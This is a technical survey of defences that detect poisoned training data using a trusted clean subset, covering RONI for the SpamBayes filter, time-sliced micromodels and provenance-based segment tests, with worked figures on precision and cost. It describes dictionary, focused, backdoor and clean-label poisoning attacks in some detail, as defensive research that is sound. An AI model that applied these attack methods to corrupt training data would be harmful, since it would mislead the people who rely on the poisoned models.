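# Detecting poisoned training data with a trusted clean subset: tests on validation accuracy, provenance and dates

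## What a trusted clean subset is and how it can expose poisoned data

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or as wanted mail, so anyone who can add to the collection can influence the model without touching its code. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute, NIST (2025). Attempts outside the laboratory followed. Around 2016, spammers sent Google's Gmail millions of emails to try to corrupt its spam filter. In another case, someone submitted near-copies of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to make the malware-scanning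 service VirusTotal misclassify the whole family. Both operators kept updating their models on data that strangers had recently submitted.

A defender who has some clean examples can use them to judge the rest of the data. This trusted set, which papers also call a base set, a clean validation set or a root dataset, may contain a few dozen images or many thousands. How much poisoned data it can expose depends first on the attacker's goal.

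### Kinds of poisoning

An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. In the spam filter example, an attacker sends spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, and so much real mail lands in the junk folder that people stop using the filter. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists "untargeted attack" and "availability attack" as other names for an indiscriminate attack.

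A targeted attack changes the model's output on one or a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. In *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning*, Cina, Grosse and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that floods a mailbox with spam containing a competitor's name. The filter learns to associate the name with spam and marks the competitor's promotions as spam too. The mailbox's owner sees nothing wrong with the other mail, and may not find out until the competitor calls to ask about the promotions.

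A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on a dataset in which some images had a yellow sticker and a false label. The model then classified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign, but still classified ordinary stop signs correctly.

A clean-label poison is a poisoned example whose label looks correct to a human, whatever the attacker's aim. For example, an attacker might alter the pixels of a photograph labelled "parrot" so slightly that a person still sees only a parrot. The network's internal representation of the altered picture, however, is very close to that of a photograph of one particular dog, so a model trained on the altered picture calls that dog a parrot. NIST defines clean-label attacks as those in which the attacker controls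 the examples but not their labels. This definition fits malware well, since an attacker can upload a file but antivirus engines assign its label.

Only indiscriminate attacks reliably show up in ordinary performance figures. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAGE* that a targeted attack affects a single input, which barely changes an average over thousands, and that clean test data don't activate a backdoor because they lack the trigger.

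### Two uses of a trusted set

One use is to test what suspect data do to a model. The defender trains a model on a training set T, trains it again on T plus a suspect example x, and measures the accuracy of both models on a trusted set V that neither has seen. The negative impact of x is the drop between them:

negative impact of x = accuracy on V after training on T − accuracy on V after training on T and x

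Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a spam-filter defence from 2008, discards examples for which this number is large. The same subtraction works for a group of examples and can also guide a search for harmful ones. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes detectors of mislabelled data that look for the subset of training examples whose removal most raises accuracy on a clean validation set. Such validation-based defences don't require knowing what poison looks like, but the harm must show up on V, and in their plain form they require a great deal of retraining.

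The other use treats the trusted set as a sample of what clean data look like, and asks how far each suspect example departs from it. A recent method of this kind comes from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, who assume 30 clean reference images for each class. They first train a classifier on the suspect data and read off its feature vector for every image, that is, the list of numbers by which an inner layer of the network represents the picture. For a suspect image with feature vector h, they then find the weighted average of the clean references of the same class that comes closest to h, with weights w₁, w₂, … that are never negative and sum to 1. What the references cannot account for is the residual:

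r = h − (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …)

A large residual is weak evidence of poisoning, because an unusual but clean photograph has one too. Yang and colleagues therefore look for a direction that many residuals in one class share, as they would if those images all contained the same trigger, and flag the images that lie far along it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the method found an average of 99.7% of the poisoned images over twelve attacks, but only 70.2% when its designers scored images by residual size alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the same change lowered detection from 99.9% to 16.0%.

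Some defences also use a trusted set to search a trained model for a hidden trigger, or to remove a backdoor by retraining the model. Neither use identifies which training data was poisoned.

### Three ways to get one

The obvious way to get a clean subset is to have people check examples by hand. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They built 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack, and gave each dataset to three inspectors. The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisons when the attacker had changed only labels, and did about as well when the attacker had changed both image and label. They missed over 86% when the attacker had altered only the image (clean-label poison). They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images. At those average rates, inspectors checking 1,000 images that include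 100 image-only poisons would accept about 818 clean images and 86 poisoned ones, so the accepted set would still be about 9.5% poison. The study covered one collection of images, and larger pictures might be easier to judge, but its results suggest that human inspection is not a dependable last resort against clean-label poison.

Checking is also slow, and the work grows with every example. Han and colleagues list how many clean examples published defences require: 100 in some cases, 1,000 in several others, and for one defence a fifth of the training data, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10.

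A defender can accept only examples from certain sources, without inspecting the examples themselves. This requires provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from, when, and what was done to it. Cina and colleagues recommend two standard computer security measures that help with this: access control, which lets only authorised people change or validate training data, and audit trails, which show who handled what. The defender then has to judge only suppliers and accounts, which are far fewer than the examples. But the protection is limited by how careful the supplier is, and for many models no suitable supplier exists. Zeng and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train only on scraped or purchased data, where every source is open to doubt.

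A third way to get a trusted subset is to take data dated before an attack could have begun. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) uses this reasoning for a somewhat different defence, a vote among models trained on data from different periods. It assumes that an attacker cannot directly set the date on which an example became available, such as the publication date on a news site. If an attack starts at time t₀, no poisoned example can then have a date before t₀, however many the attacker produces. The paper describes an attack by its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its duration (how long it lasted). A defender who can put a limit on the earliness gets a trusted set without inspecting any examples, provided the dates are accurate, which has to be established separately.

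### Three assumptions

Defences that rely on a trusted set all assume, in some form, that the poison has a measurable effect or leaves a measurable trace, and that the trusted set is clean and resembles the data the model will be used on.

An attacker can make smaller changes to the data to get past a detector, but Cina and colleagues note that smaller changes also affect the model less. Attackers therefore have some reason to make changes large enough to measure, though this doesn't guarantee detection. NIST reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. If most photographs of sheep show grass, a model will learn grass as a sign of sheep, and a planted sticker is statistically the same kind of feature. Every detector therefore adds an assumption, stated or unstated.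 Yang and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker targets a single class, so that this class stands out from the others.

The trusted set needs to be clean because poисoned examples among the references make other poisoned examples look normal, and those in a validation set can raise a model's score for misbehaving. Zeng and colleagues disabled one detector with just one poisoned image among 100.

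People most easily forget the assumption that the trusted data resemble the suspect data. In an example from malware detection, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained a classifier on harmless Android apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app markets. It found 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when the malware also came from Google Play. The web address of Google Play was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to tell the app markets apart. A defender whose trusted and suspect data come from different sources runs the same risk, and may build a detector that picks out data from the other source instead of poisoned data.

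Even within a single source, the trusted set has to cover the variety of the data. Han and colleagues' method compares images with a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned. It wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the clean examples were spread evenly over the classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when those examples were drawn at random.

These last two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The surest way to keep a trusted set clean is to be strict about where and when the data come from, but that makes the set narrower. In the archive of news headlines that Wang and Feizi use, most categories are active in only some of the months between 2012 and 2017. A trusted set of the oldest headlines would be the safest from a late attack, but it would lack categories that a later model has to recognise.

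### Measuring a detector

Studies in this area often use four measures. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of poisoned examples that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The attack success rate describes the poisoned model rather than the detector. It is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

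A detector can have a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate even though nearly all the samples it flags are clean. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 samples are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag 95 poisoned samples and 4,995 clean ones, so about 98% of the flagged samples would be clean.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
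|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Precision is 95 out of 5,090, or about 1.9%. For every poison in the pile there are more than 50 innocent samples. The cause is the base rate, the share of poison in the data before anyone looks. With p for that share, the general formula is:

precision = (p × true-positive rate) / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

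When p is tiny, the share of the detector's flags that are correct depends mostly on its false-positive rate. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, that rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%.

Security researchers have long known about this problem. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) traces it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, which argued that intrusion detection is useless without a very low false-alarm rate. Erbacher complains that the field still had no clear idea how low that rate must be. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall when looking for rare events, and poison is usually rare. According to earlier work cited by Han and colleagues, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains. If that share of the data were poisoned, the detector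 in the table would have a precision of about 0.2%.

Experiments often use far more poison than this, which inflates precision. In one test by Yang and colleagues, 1% of the CIFAR-10 images carried a simple patch trigger. Their detector had a true-positive rate of 98.2% and a false-positive rate of 1.02%. It therefore flagged about 491 poisoned and 505 clean images, a precision of just under half. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged data. Deleting 505 clean images out of 50,000 does little harm, and across their CIFAR-10 attacks the retrained models came within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained on the original clean data. The same precision could be a serious problem if a person has to investigate every alarm, or if the flagged data are scarce medical records. Han and colleagues report a "false-positive rate among removed examples", which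 is one minus precision and has a different denominator from the usual false-positive rate.

Attack success rate measures effects of an attack that accuracy can miss, so *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) recommends using it alongside accuracy on clean test data. For a backdoor, researchers usually add the trigger to test inputs and count how many the model assigns to the attacker's class. A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify a single input, so they repeat the whole attack and count successes. Han and colleagues ran 20 repetitions, so a 5% success rate in their results means one success.

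A defence can achieve a low attack success rate but discard a lot of clean data. Against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the method of Han and colleagues and an older defence called EPIC, which uses no verified examples, both cut the success rate from 95% to 5%. The newer method removed about 897 images on average, while EPIC removed about 20,174, or 40% of the training set, of which only about 60 were poisoned.

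## 2008–2010: Rejecting examples that lower accuracy on held-out data

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed Reject On Negative Impact to defend SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They published the defence in 2008, together with the attacks it was meant to stop, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The paper considers an organisation that pools its users' mail and retrains the filter on it every week or so.

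SpamBayes learns by counting words. For each word w it takes s(w), the share of spam training emails that contain the word, and h(w), the share of legitimate training emails that contain it, and computes a score:

score of w = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Word scores range from 0, for words that occur only in legitimate mail, to 1, for words that occur only in spam. The filter then moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value. To classify a new email, it combines the scores of up to 150 of the email's most informative words into one number between 0 and 1. With the default settings, it marks the email as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues treat marking a legitimate email as unsure as nearly as bad as marking it as spam, because the user may have to look for it in another folder.

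### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Anyone who can email the organisation can change these counts. The attacker doesn't need to fake a label, because the attack emails are spam and the filter trains on them as spam. Inspecting the emails wouldn't help much either. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, doubts that anyone except the most sophisticated users could tell which spam might damage a filter.

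The dictionary attack is the indiscriminate padded-spam attack described earlier, with a huge list of words in each email. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, added 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000, half of it spam, and measured how much legitimate mail the filter then marked as spam or unsure:

| Words in each attack email | Legitimate mail misclassified |
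|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet, a network of discussion groups | 37% |
| The 25,000 most frequent words on Usenet | 19% |
| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

The Usenet lists worked better than the dictionary because they include slang and common misspellings. These attacks add few emails but a lot of text. When dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

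The focused attack is targeted, like the earlier example of spam containing a competitor's name, but it aims at one expected email, such as a rival's bid. The attack emails include as many of that email's words as the attacker can guess. In Nelson's tests, the attacker knew half the words of the target email and again controlled 1% of the training mail. The filter misclassified the target more than 90% of the time. The 2008 paper had found a rate of only 32% with 100 attack emails in a 5,000-message inbox. Nelson attributes the difference to a more accurate set-up, in which he used only targets of more than 100 words and fixed the share of words the attacker knew, whereas the earlier test had let that share vary randomly.

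### How RONI tests a message

RONI measures directly what a suspect email Q does to the filter:

1. From the mail supplied for training, draw a training set T of 20 messages and a validation set V of 50 messages. Do this five times.
2. For each of the five pairs, train one filter on T and another on T plus Q.
3. Run both filters on V and count how many more messages the second one gets wrong.
4. Average this change over the five pairs.
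5. If the average is worse than some threshold, leave Q out of the training data.

Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 attack messages, 15 from each of seven variants of the dictionary attack. Every attack message lowered the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message lowered it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between the two figures flags all the attack messages and none of the ordinary spam.

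The separation was clean, but the experiment was small, and its designers called it preliminary. They drew their samples from mail that was half spam, so each validation set held about 25 legitimate emails. A loss of 6.8 emails is about 27% of the legitimate mail, and the most harmful ordinary spam message caused a loss of about 18%. The two groups are only 2.4 emails apart. All 120 ordinary messages were spam, so the experiment could not show how often RONI would reject legitimate mail.

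The other defence in the 2008 paper left the training data unchanged and adjusted the filter's cut-offs to fit the scores that messages received after an attack. This stopped the filter from marking legitimate mail as spam, but with just 1% attack mail, the filter marked almost all spam as unsure.

### Why the training set has only 20 messages

Twenty emails are far too few to train a usable spam filter, but they make the effect of one more email easy to see. Suppose that a word occurs in 10% of legitimate emails and in no spam, so its score is 0. If T contains ten legitimate emails and ten spam emails, adding one attack email that contains the word raises s(w) to 1/11. Leaving aside the correction for rare words, the new score is:

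(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/10) ≈ 0.48

One email has turned a clear sign of legitimate mail into a nearly neutral word. In a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, the same attack email would raise s(w) to only 1/5,001 and the score to about 0.002. The filter would behave almost as before, and a test for negative impact would detect nothing. Most words also don't appear in a small T. If the attack email contains such a word, the word's score before the correction is 1, because the only email containing it is spam.

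The drawback is that ordinary emails also have more influence. A harmless spam message with some everyday vocabulary shifts the scores of those words in the same way, which is probably why some of the 120 ordinary messages did so much damage. A larger T would reduce this noise but also weaken the signal from the attack.

Testing on a small training set T also assumes that harm to a filter trained on 20 emails predicts harm to the real filter trained on thousands. This is reasonable for dictionary attacks, because the attacker sends many emails that all shift the scores of the same words in the same direction. One attack email added to 20 ordinary ones makes up about 5% of the sample, more than the 1% that was enough to spoil the full-size filter.

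### Resolution and cost

With 50 validation messages, the smallest change a single comparison can detect is one message, or two percentage points of accuracy. Averaging over five pairs reduces this to a fifth of a message, or 0.4 points. In practice, an attack email must have a much larger effect to be distinguished from ordinary spam, because a single ordinary spam message can reduce the number of correctly classified emails by up to 4.4.

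Nelson and colleagues found that RONI could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary ones. Their explanation is that a dictionary attack harms mail of all kinds, including the mail in V, while a focused attack harms one future email that may resemble nothing in V. Suppose an attack blocks only emails of a kind that makes up one in 1,000 legitimate messages. The five validation sets contain about 125 legitimate emails in total, so the chance that none is of that kind is 0.999¹²⁵, or about 88%. If one is, and the filter gets it wrong, the average number of errors per set rises by 0.2, which is far less than harmless spam can cause. More validation data would make the measurement finer, but it would help only if the extra emails resembled the target, which the defender doesn't know. Researchers returned to this problem about a decade later, with other models and attacks.

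RONI also takes a lot of computation. To screen 10,000 emails with the same five samples, a defender trains five filters without a suspect email and 50,000 with one. Each of those 50,000 learns from 21 emails, so training processes about 1.05 million emails, roughly 100 times the 10,000 it would process without screening. The defender also classifies 50 validation messages with every filter, which takes about 2.5 million classifications. Drawing fresh samples for each suspect email would double both the training and the classification.

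SpamBayes is an easy case because it trains by adding to word counts, and the order of the emails doesn't affect the result. A defender can add one email's words to the counts for T, classify the validation messages, and subtract the words again. This shortcut isn't available for a model that needs a long training run each time. Even for SpamBayes, a later and more elaborate version of RONI made training take about 100 times as long, though its developers had not optimised the code and noted that the tests could run in parallel.

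### From the mail pool to a trusted set

The 2008 procedure draws T and V from "the initial pool of emails given to SpamBayes for training", with no mention of a clean set. In real use, the attacker has been adding emails to that pool. If 1% of the pool is attack mail, a sample of 20 contains at least one attack email about 18% of the time. RONI then underestimates the harm from the next attack email. In the example above, an attack email already in T would have raised the word's score to 0.5, and a second would raise it only to about 0.65. Averaging over five samples gives some protection against one bad draw, but less as the share of poison grows.

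Two publications from 2010 separate the examples that RONI tests from the data it tests them against. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) takes an initial training set as given and has a separate set of candidates for admission. The test adds a candidate to a "base training set" and compares the filters trained with and without it on a "quiz set" of examples with known labels. Nelson's thesis calls the initial set D(train) and the candidate set D(suspect), and credits a preliminary version of RONI to a 2008 master's thesis by Udam Saini. Later descriptions of RONI often treat the initial set as trusted, which is a natural reading when only the other set is called suspect.

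Neither publication claims that the initial set is guaranteed clean, though. Correct labels don't guarantee this, since a dictionary attack email correctly labelled as spam is still poison. In the 2010 experiments, the initial set came from a research collection based on emails from the energy company Enron, with spam added, and the attack emails appeared only among the candidates. The experiments therefore tested RONI in the favourable case where the initial set is free of these attacks.

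### The calibrated version

The 2010 version also has a rule for setting the threshold. The defender begins with about 1,000 emails, half of them spam, and sets aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam messages as a calibration set. From the other 950, the defender draws three pairs of 100 training and 100 quiz messages. (Barreno and colleagues describe three pairs in their set-up but mention five when they discuss the cost.) The defender first tests each calibration email as if it were suspect, recording how it changes the number of legitimate emails and the number of spam emails that the filter gets right. This shows how much ordinary emails move each number, and gives a threshold for each:

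threshold = median change − 3 × standard deviation of the changes

The defender rejects a suspect email if its average effect on either number falls below the threshold. The rule adapts to the noise in the defender's own mail, so the defender doesn't need a figure such as 6.8 from someone else's experiment.

Calibrated RONI again caught every dictionary attack email, because each one moved the error rates by more than five standard deviations from the median, well past the threshold. When attack emails made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000, the strongest dictionary attack left the filter classifying 4.6% of legitimate emails correctly. With RONI, it classified 95% correctly.

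This time the researchers also tested RONI on ordinary mail, and it wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate emails and 3.1% of spam. If the effects of ordinary emails followed a bell curve, about 0.3% at most would fall below one of the two thresholds, so extreme effects were roughly ten times as common as a bell curve would suggest. At these rates, if 1% of an inbox of 1,000 emails were attacks, RONI would reject all ten attack emails and about 29 ordinary ones, a precision of roughly 25%.

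Rejecting some untampered messages may be acceptable if the filter merely skips them. In a test with no attack, RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 97% to 95% and raised the share of spam classified correctly from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that training on some ordinary emails does the filter more harm than good. RONI can therefore improve one part of a model's performance by removing data that nobody tampered with, so a rejection is poor evidence of an attack.

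Focused attacks still got through. RONI removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them, probably because emails with more of the right words overlap more with the quiz messages. The effect on the targets, averaged over 35 attacks, was modest:

| Share of the target's words known to the attacker | Targets classified as legitimate without RONI | With RONI |
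|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

A well-informed attacker still kept about four out of five targets from being classified as legitimate.

### Other gaps

RONI may reject a correctly labeled example of a new type of spam if it resembles legitimate mail in the reference set, because training on it causes errors on that set. The filter then learns about the new spam more slowly. Barreno and colleagues raise this possibility but do not measure it. The problem arises from judging new data by old data, and a defender who freezes the reference set for safety makes it worse.

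*Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added a third attack, which gets spam into the inbox. In the version in Nelson's thesis, the attacker sends emails with harmless text but the headers typical of the attacker's own spam. If users label these emails as legitimate, the filter learns to treat the headers as signs of legitimate mail. With 1% of the training mail, the attack raised the share of the attacker's later spam that the filter failed to mark as spam from about 10% to more than 80%. It barely affected other mail, so a check on average accuracy would find little change. Nelson's RONI results cover only the dictionary and focused attacks.

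It was unclear at the time how much any of this mattered in practice. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wrote that a 2004 report had described a very similar technique and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. He still thought RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attacks. Nelson's thesis reproduces four real emails from 2006 to 2010 that consist of strings of unconnected words and look like attempts at poisoning. However, he had not seen such emails in the numbers needed to affect a large commercial filter.

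Mason also wondered whether limiting the number of words learned from each message would be enough. Nelson considers a similar defence, discarding very long emails, and objects that an attacker can split the dictionary across more, shorter emails with a similar effect. Splitting the dictionary could also work against RONI, because RONI tests one email at a time and each piece would do only a fraction of the damage. The 2010 tests used whole dictionaries, so they don't show how small the pieces would have to be to get past the threshold. One remedy is to test messages in groups, which requires a way to decide which messages belong together.

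## 2008–2017: Testing data in groups that share a date or a source

A poisoned example that does too little damage to measure may belong to an attack that does a lot. In the earlier spam-filter calculation, one attack email in a training set of 10,000 raised the score of an everyday word from 0 to only about 0.002. If a single account had sent 100 such emails, the score would be:

(100/5,100) / (100/5,100 + 1/10) ≈ 0.16

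Removing that account's mail would bring the score back to 0. A defender who tests the account as a whole can therefore measure the effect in a full-size training set. Splitting a dictionary over many short emails also gains the attacker little if one account sends them all. Sorting examples into groups is difficult because the defender doesn't yet know which are poisoned. Between 2008 and 2017, researchers grouped examples by when they arrived and who sent them, which an attacker often can't choose.

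### Micromodels: a vote among time slices

In 2008, the year of the first RONI paper, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues sorted training data by time to protect anomaly detectors (*Casting out Demons*). An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. It usually learns from unlabelled recordings of traffic. If a recording contains an attack, the detector learns to treat it as normal and ignores it from then on, even if the attacker didn't mean to poison the data.

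The defence works as follows:

1. Cut the recording into slices of a few hours and train a small detector, called a micromodel, on each slice.
2. Have every micromodel label every packet of traffic as normal (0) or abnormal (1).
3. Average the labels each packet receives, either equally or with more weight for micromodels that learned from more packets.
4. Discard packets whose average is above a cut-off c, and train the final detector on the rest.

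This method doesn't need a trusted set, but it relies on each attack being short enough to appear in only some of the slices. Suppose that 100 micromodels have equal votes and c is 0.35. If an attack appears in 20 slices, the micromodels from those slices accept its packets, but the other 80 should reject them. The average vote is then 0.80, which is above c, so the method removes the packets. If the attack appears in 70 slices, the average is 0.30 and the method keeps them. In general, the method removes an attack only if the share of slices that contain it is below 1 − c.

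Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of real traffic from three hosts, about four million packets. They trained micromodels on the first 300 hours, used them to clean the next 100, and tested the final detector on the last 100. Slices of three hours worked better than slices of six or twelve. They tried two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both look for unusual byte patterns:

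| Detector and host | Attack packets detected, without and with cleaning | False-positive rate, without and with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0%, 100% | 0.07%, 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0%, 100% | 0.01%, 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0%, 100% | 0.04%, 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0%, 76.76% | 0.84%, 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40%, 61% | 6.02%, 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.19%, 86.54% | 64.14%, 2.40% |

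Anagram's detection rate rose from 0% to 100%. These figures are for the cut-offs that gave the best detection, and they include only the attacks the researchers knew were in the traffic, because nobody had a complete list.

Even the low false-positive rates produced many false alarms, because attacks were so rare. On the host www1, 99 of about 775,000 test packets were attacks. *Data Sanitization* (2007), an earlier workshop paper on the same method, reports 776 false alerts there alongside the 99 true ones, a precision of about 11%. Cretu and colleagues planned to send flagged packets to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server to see whether they did any harm. They also accepted that the vote removes rare legitimate traffic, and regarded much of that traffic as useless for describing normal behaviour.

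### Attacks that last

The method fails if an attack lasts long enough. When Cretu and colleagues inserted the same attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the host. An attacker who knows about the vote could exploit this by starting early and continuing the attack.

Repetition helped the attacker only if the packets stayed the same. In another test, the researchers used a tool that disguises attack code differently each time, and put 20 of the resulting samples into each of 100 slices. The micromodels still rejected all 100 samples in the data to be cleaned, because on average 82% of the byte sequences in a sample were new to the micromodels.

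To counter persistent attacks, Cretu and colleagues proposed that separate sites share models of the traffic they had rejected, because an attack that fills one site's recording may be brief or absent at another. In tests where one of the three hosts had learned an attack as normal and the other two hadn't, sharing raised average detection from about 45–52% to 100%. The faster method deleted from the poisoned model whatever it had in common with the other sites' rejected traffic. This took under half a minute but at least roughly doubled the false-positive rate, because traffic that is abnormal at one site can be normal at another. Rechecking the training packets and building a new model avoided the increase but took 11 to 33 minutes. With either method, a dishonest partner could share a misleading model, and the researchers left that problem for later work.

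The vote also needs accurate timestamps, which are easy to get when the defender's own equipment records each packet as it arrives, and harder to get for data collected elsewhere. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, tried to use micromodels against a targeted attack on four classifiers. They couldn't apply micromodels to an image collection because the images had no reliable timestamps. On a malware detector, the micromodels rejected all the training data.

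On a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, micromodels found the poisoned examples but also rejected many of the genuine positive ones. They corrected none of the errors the attacker caused and cut the classifier's performance to a third of its original level. Only 268 of the 4,140 vulnerabilities in that dataset counted as exploited, so each slice probably had too few for a micromodel to learn from. Micromodels did best on a system that predicts data breaches from records of network activity over time, where they corrected 55% of the errors while performance fell from 98% to 91% of its original level.

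### Grouping by source

In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM grouped data by source instead and again used a trusted set. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* considers a model that learns from many devices or accounts, only some of which an attacker controls. The attacker can change the measurements and labels those sources send, but not the provenance record of which source sent them.

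The defender picks one provenance feature, such as the sensor, user account, location or firmware version, and divides the untrusted data into segments that share a value. The test then runs through the segments one by one:

1. Train a model on all the untrusted data still in use.
2. Train another on the same data without the segment.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted set.
4. If the model without the segment is more accurate, discard the segment for good.

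The difference between the two accuracies is the segment's negative impact. RONI adds one example to a small training sample, while this test removes a whole segment from the full training set.

The provenance record has to be genuine. The IBM team relied on systems that protect such records cryptographically, but thought that some ordinary records would also do. For example, a fraudster can misreport a credit card purchase but can't choose which account the card company posts it to. But a genuine record doesn't guarantee honest data. A 2018 follow-up by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, describes a regulator that measures factory emissions to learn which chemicals harm air quality. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical next to the sensor on days when the air is otherwise clean. The sensor would correctly sign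 the reading, but a model trained on it would learn the wrong relationship. Because the readings are signed, the defender still knows that all of the manager's poison carries the names of the same few sensors.

### What grouping costs

Testing whole segments takes far fewer training runs than testing examples one at a time. In IBM's comparison, calibrated RONI tested each suspect point with ten samples of 20 points. For 1,200 points from twelve devices, that means training 12,000 models with a suspect point. The provenance defence trains twelve models, each without one device's data, plus a comparison model that it retrains whenever it discards a segment.

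The saving is smaller than these counts suggest, because each provenance model learns from nearly all the data and each RONI model from only 21 points. For n points in k segments, the models that each leave out one segment process about k × n points in total, while calibrated RONI processes about 210 × n. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the provenance method loses its advantage at around 210 segments. A company that treated each of its thousands of customer accounts as a segment would be far past that, and a single account would have too little effect to measure.

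For such cases, the 2018 paper proposes drawing 10 to 20 segments at random, training on them with and without the suspect segment, and averaging the results over several draws. This is close to RONI's original procedure, but with segments instead of emails. It requires less computation and makes each segment's effect larger, but natural differences between the sampled segments add noise.

Another weakness of the 2017 procedure is that it discards a segment for any gain in accuracy, however small, and removing a harmless segment can raise accuracy slightly by luck. The 2018 version first measures the effect of harmless segments. In each of 20 trials, the defender takes a segment's worth of data from the trusted set, treats it as suspect, and records how it changes accuracy on the remaining trusted data. The threshold is the average change plus one standard deviation. If the changes followed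 a bell curve, about 16% of harmless segments would still exceed it, so a defender who needs to keep honest sources would want a higher threshold.

### Evaluating a source without trusted data

The IBM team also designed a version for defenders who have no trusted set. It randomly splits each source's data into a training half and an evaluation half. To test a source, the defender trains one model with that source's training half and one without it, then compares the two models on the other sources' evaluation halves. If the model trained without the source does better, the defender removes both halves of that source's data.

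Baracaldo and colleagues used a small simulation to show that leaving out the source's own evaluation data is essential. They generated 200 legitimate points, each with a position x and a label of 0 or 1. The further x lies above 0, the more likely the label is 1, so the best boundary between the labels is at 0. They then added 30 poisoned points from one source, all labelled 0, with ten at x = 10 and twenty at x = 1. Logistic regression, a standard method for finding such a boundary, put it at 2.84 with the poisoned points and at −0.20 without them.

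| Evaluation data | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 82% | 78% |
| All sources except the suspect one | 82% | 93% |

In the first row, removing the poison appears to make the model worse because the evaluation data also contains the source's points at x = 1, which are falsely labeled 0. With its boundary at 2.84, the model predicts 0 for those points, matching the false labels. After the boundary moves back to −0.20, the model correctly predicts 1, but these predictions are counted as errors. Once the source's points are excluded from the evaluation data, removing the poison from the training data raises accuracy from 82% to 93%, which exposes the poison.

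A defender without provenance can't make this correction, because nothing links the suspect points in the training half to those in the evaluation half. Even with provenance, the remaining evaluation data can still be poisoned. In the 2018 tests, this version improved the final model when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but did no better than no defence once the share reached 25%.

### The device experiments

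To test the version with a trusted set, Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that feed data to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The main experiment used artificial points with two features. The attack took legitimate points, switched their labels and moved them towards the other class. Ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied 1,000 training points, 200 of them poisoned. The 2018 paper describes the same experiment as having 1,000 legitimate points plus 200 poisoned ones, which fits better with twelve devices contributing equally. The results are averages over 20 runs, measured on 5,000 separate clean points.

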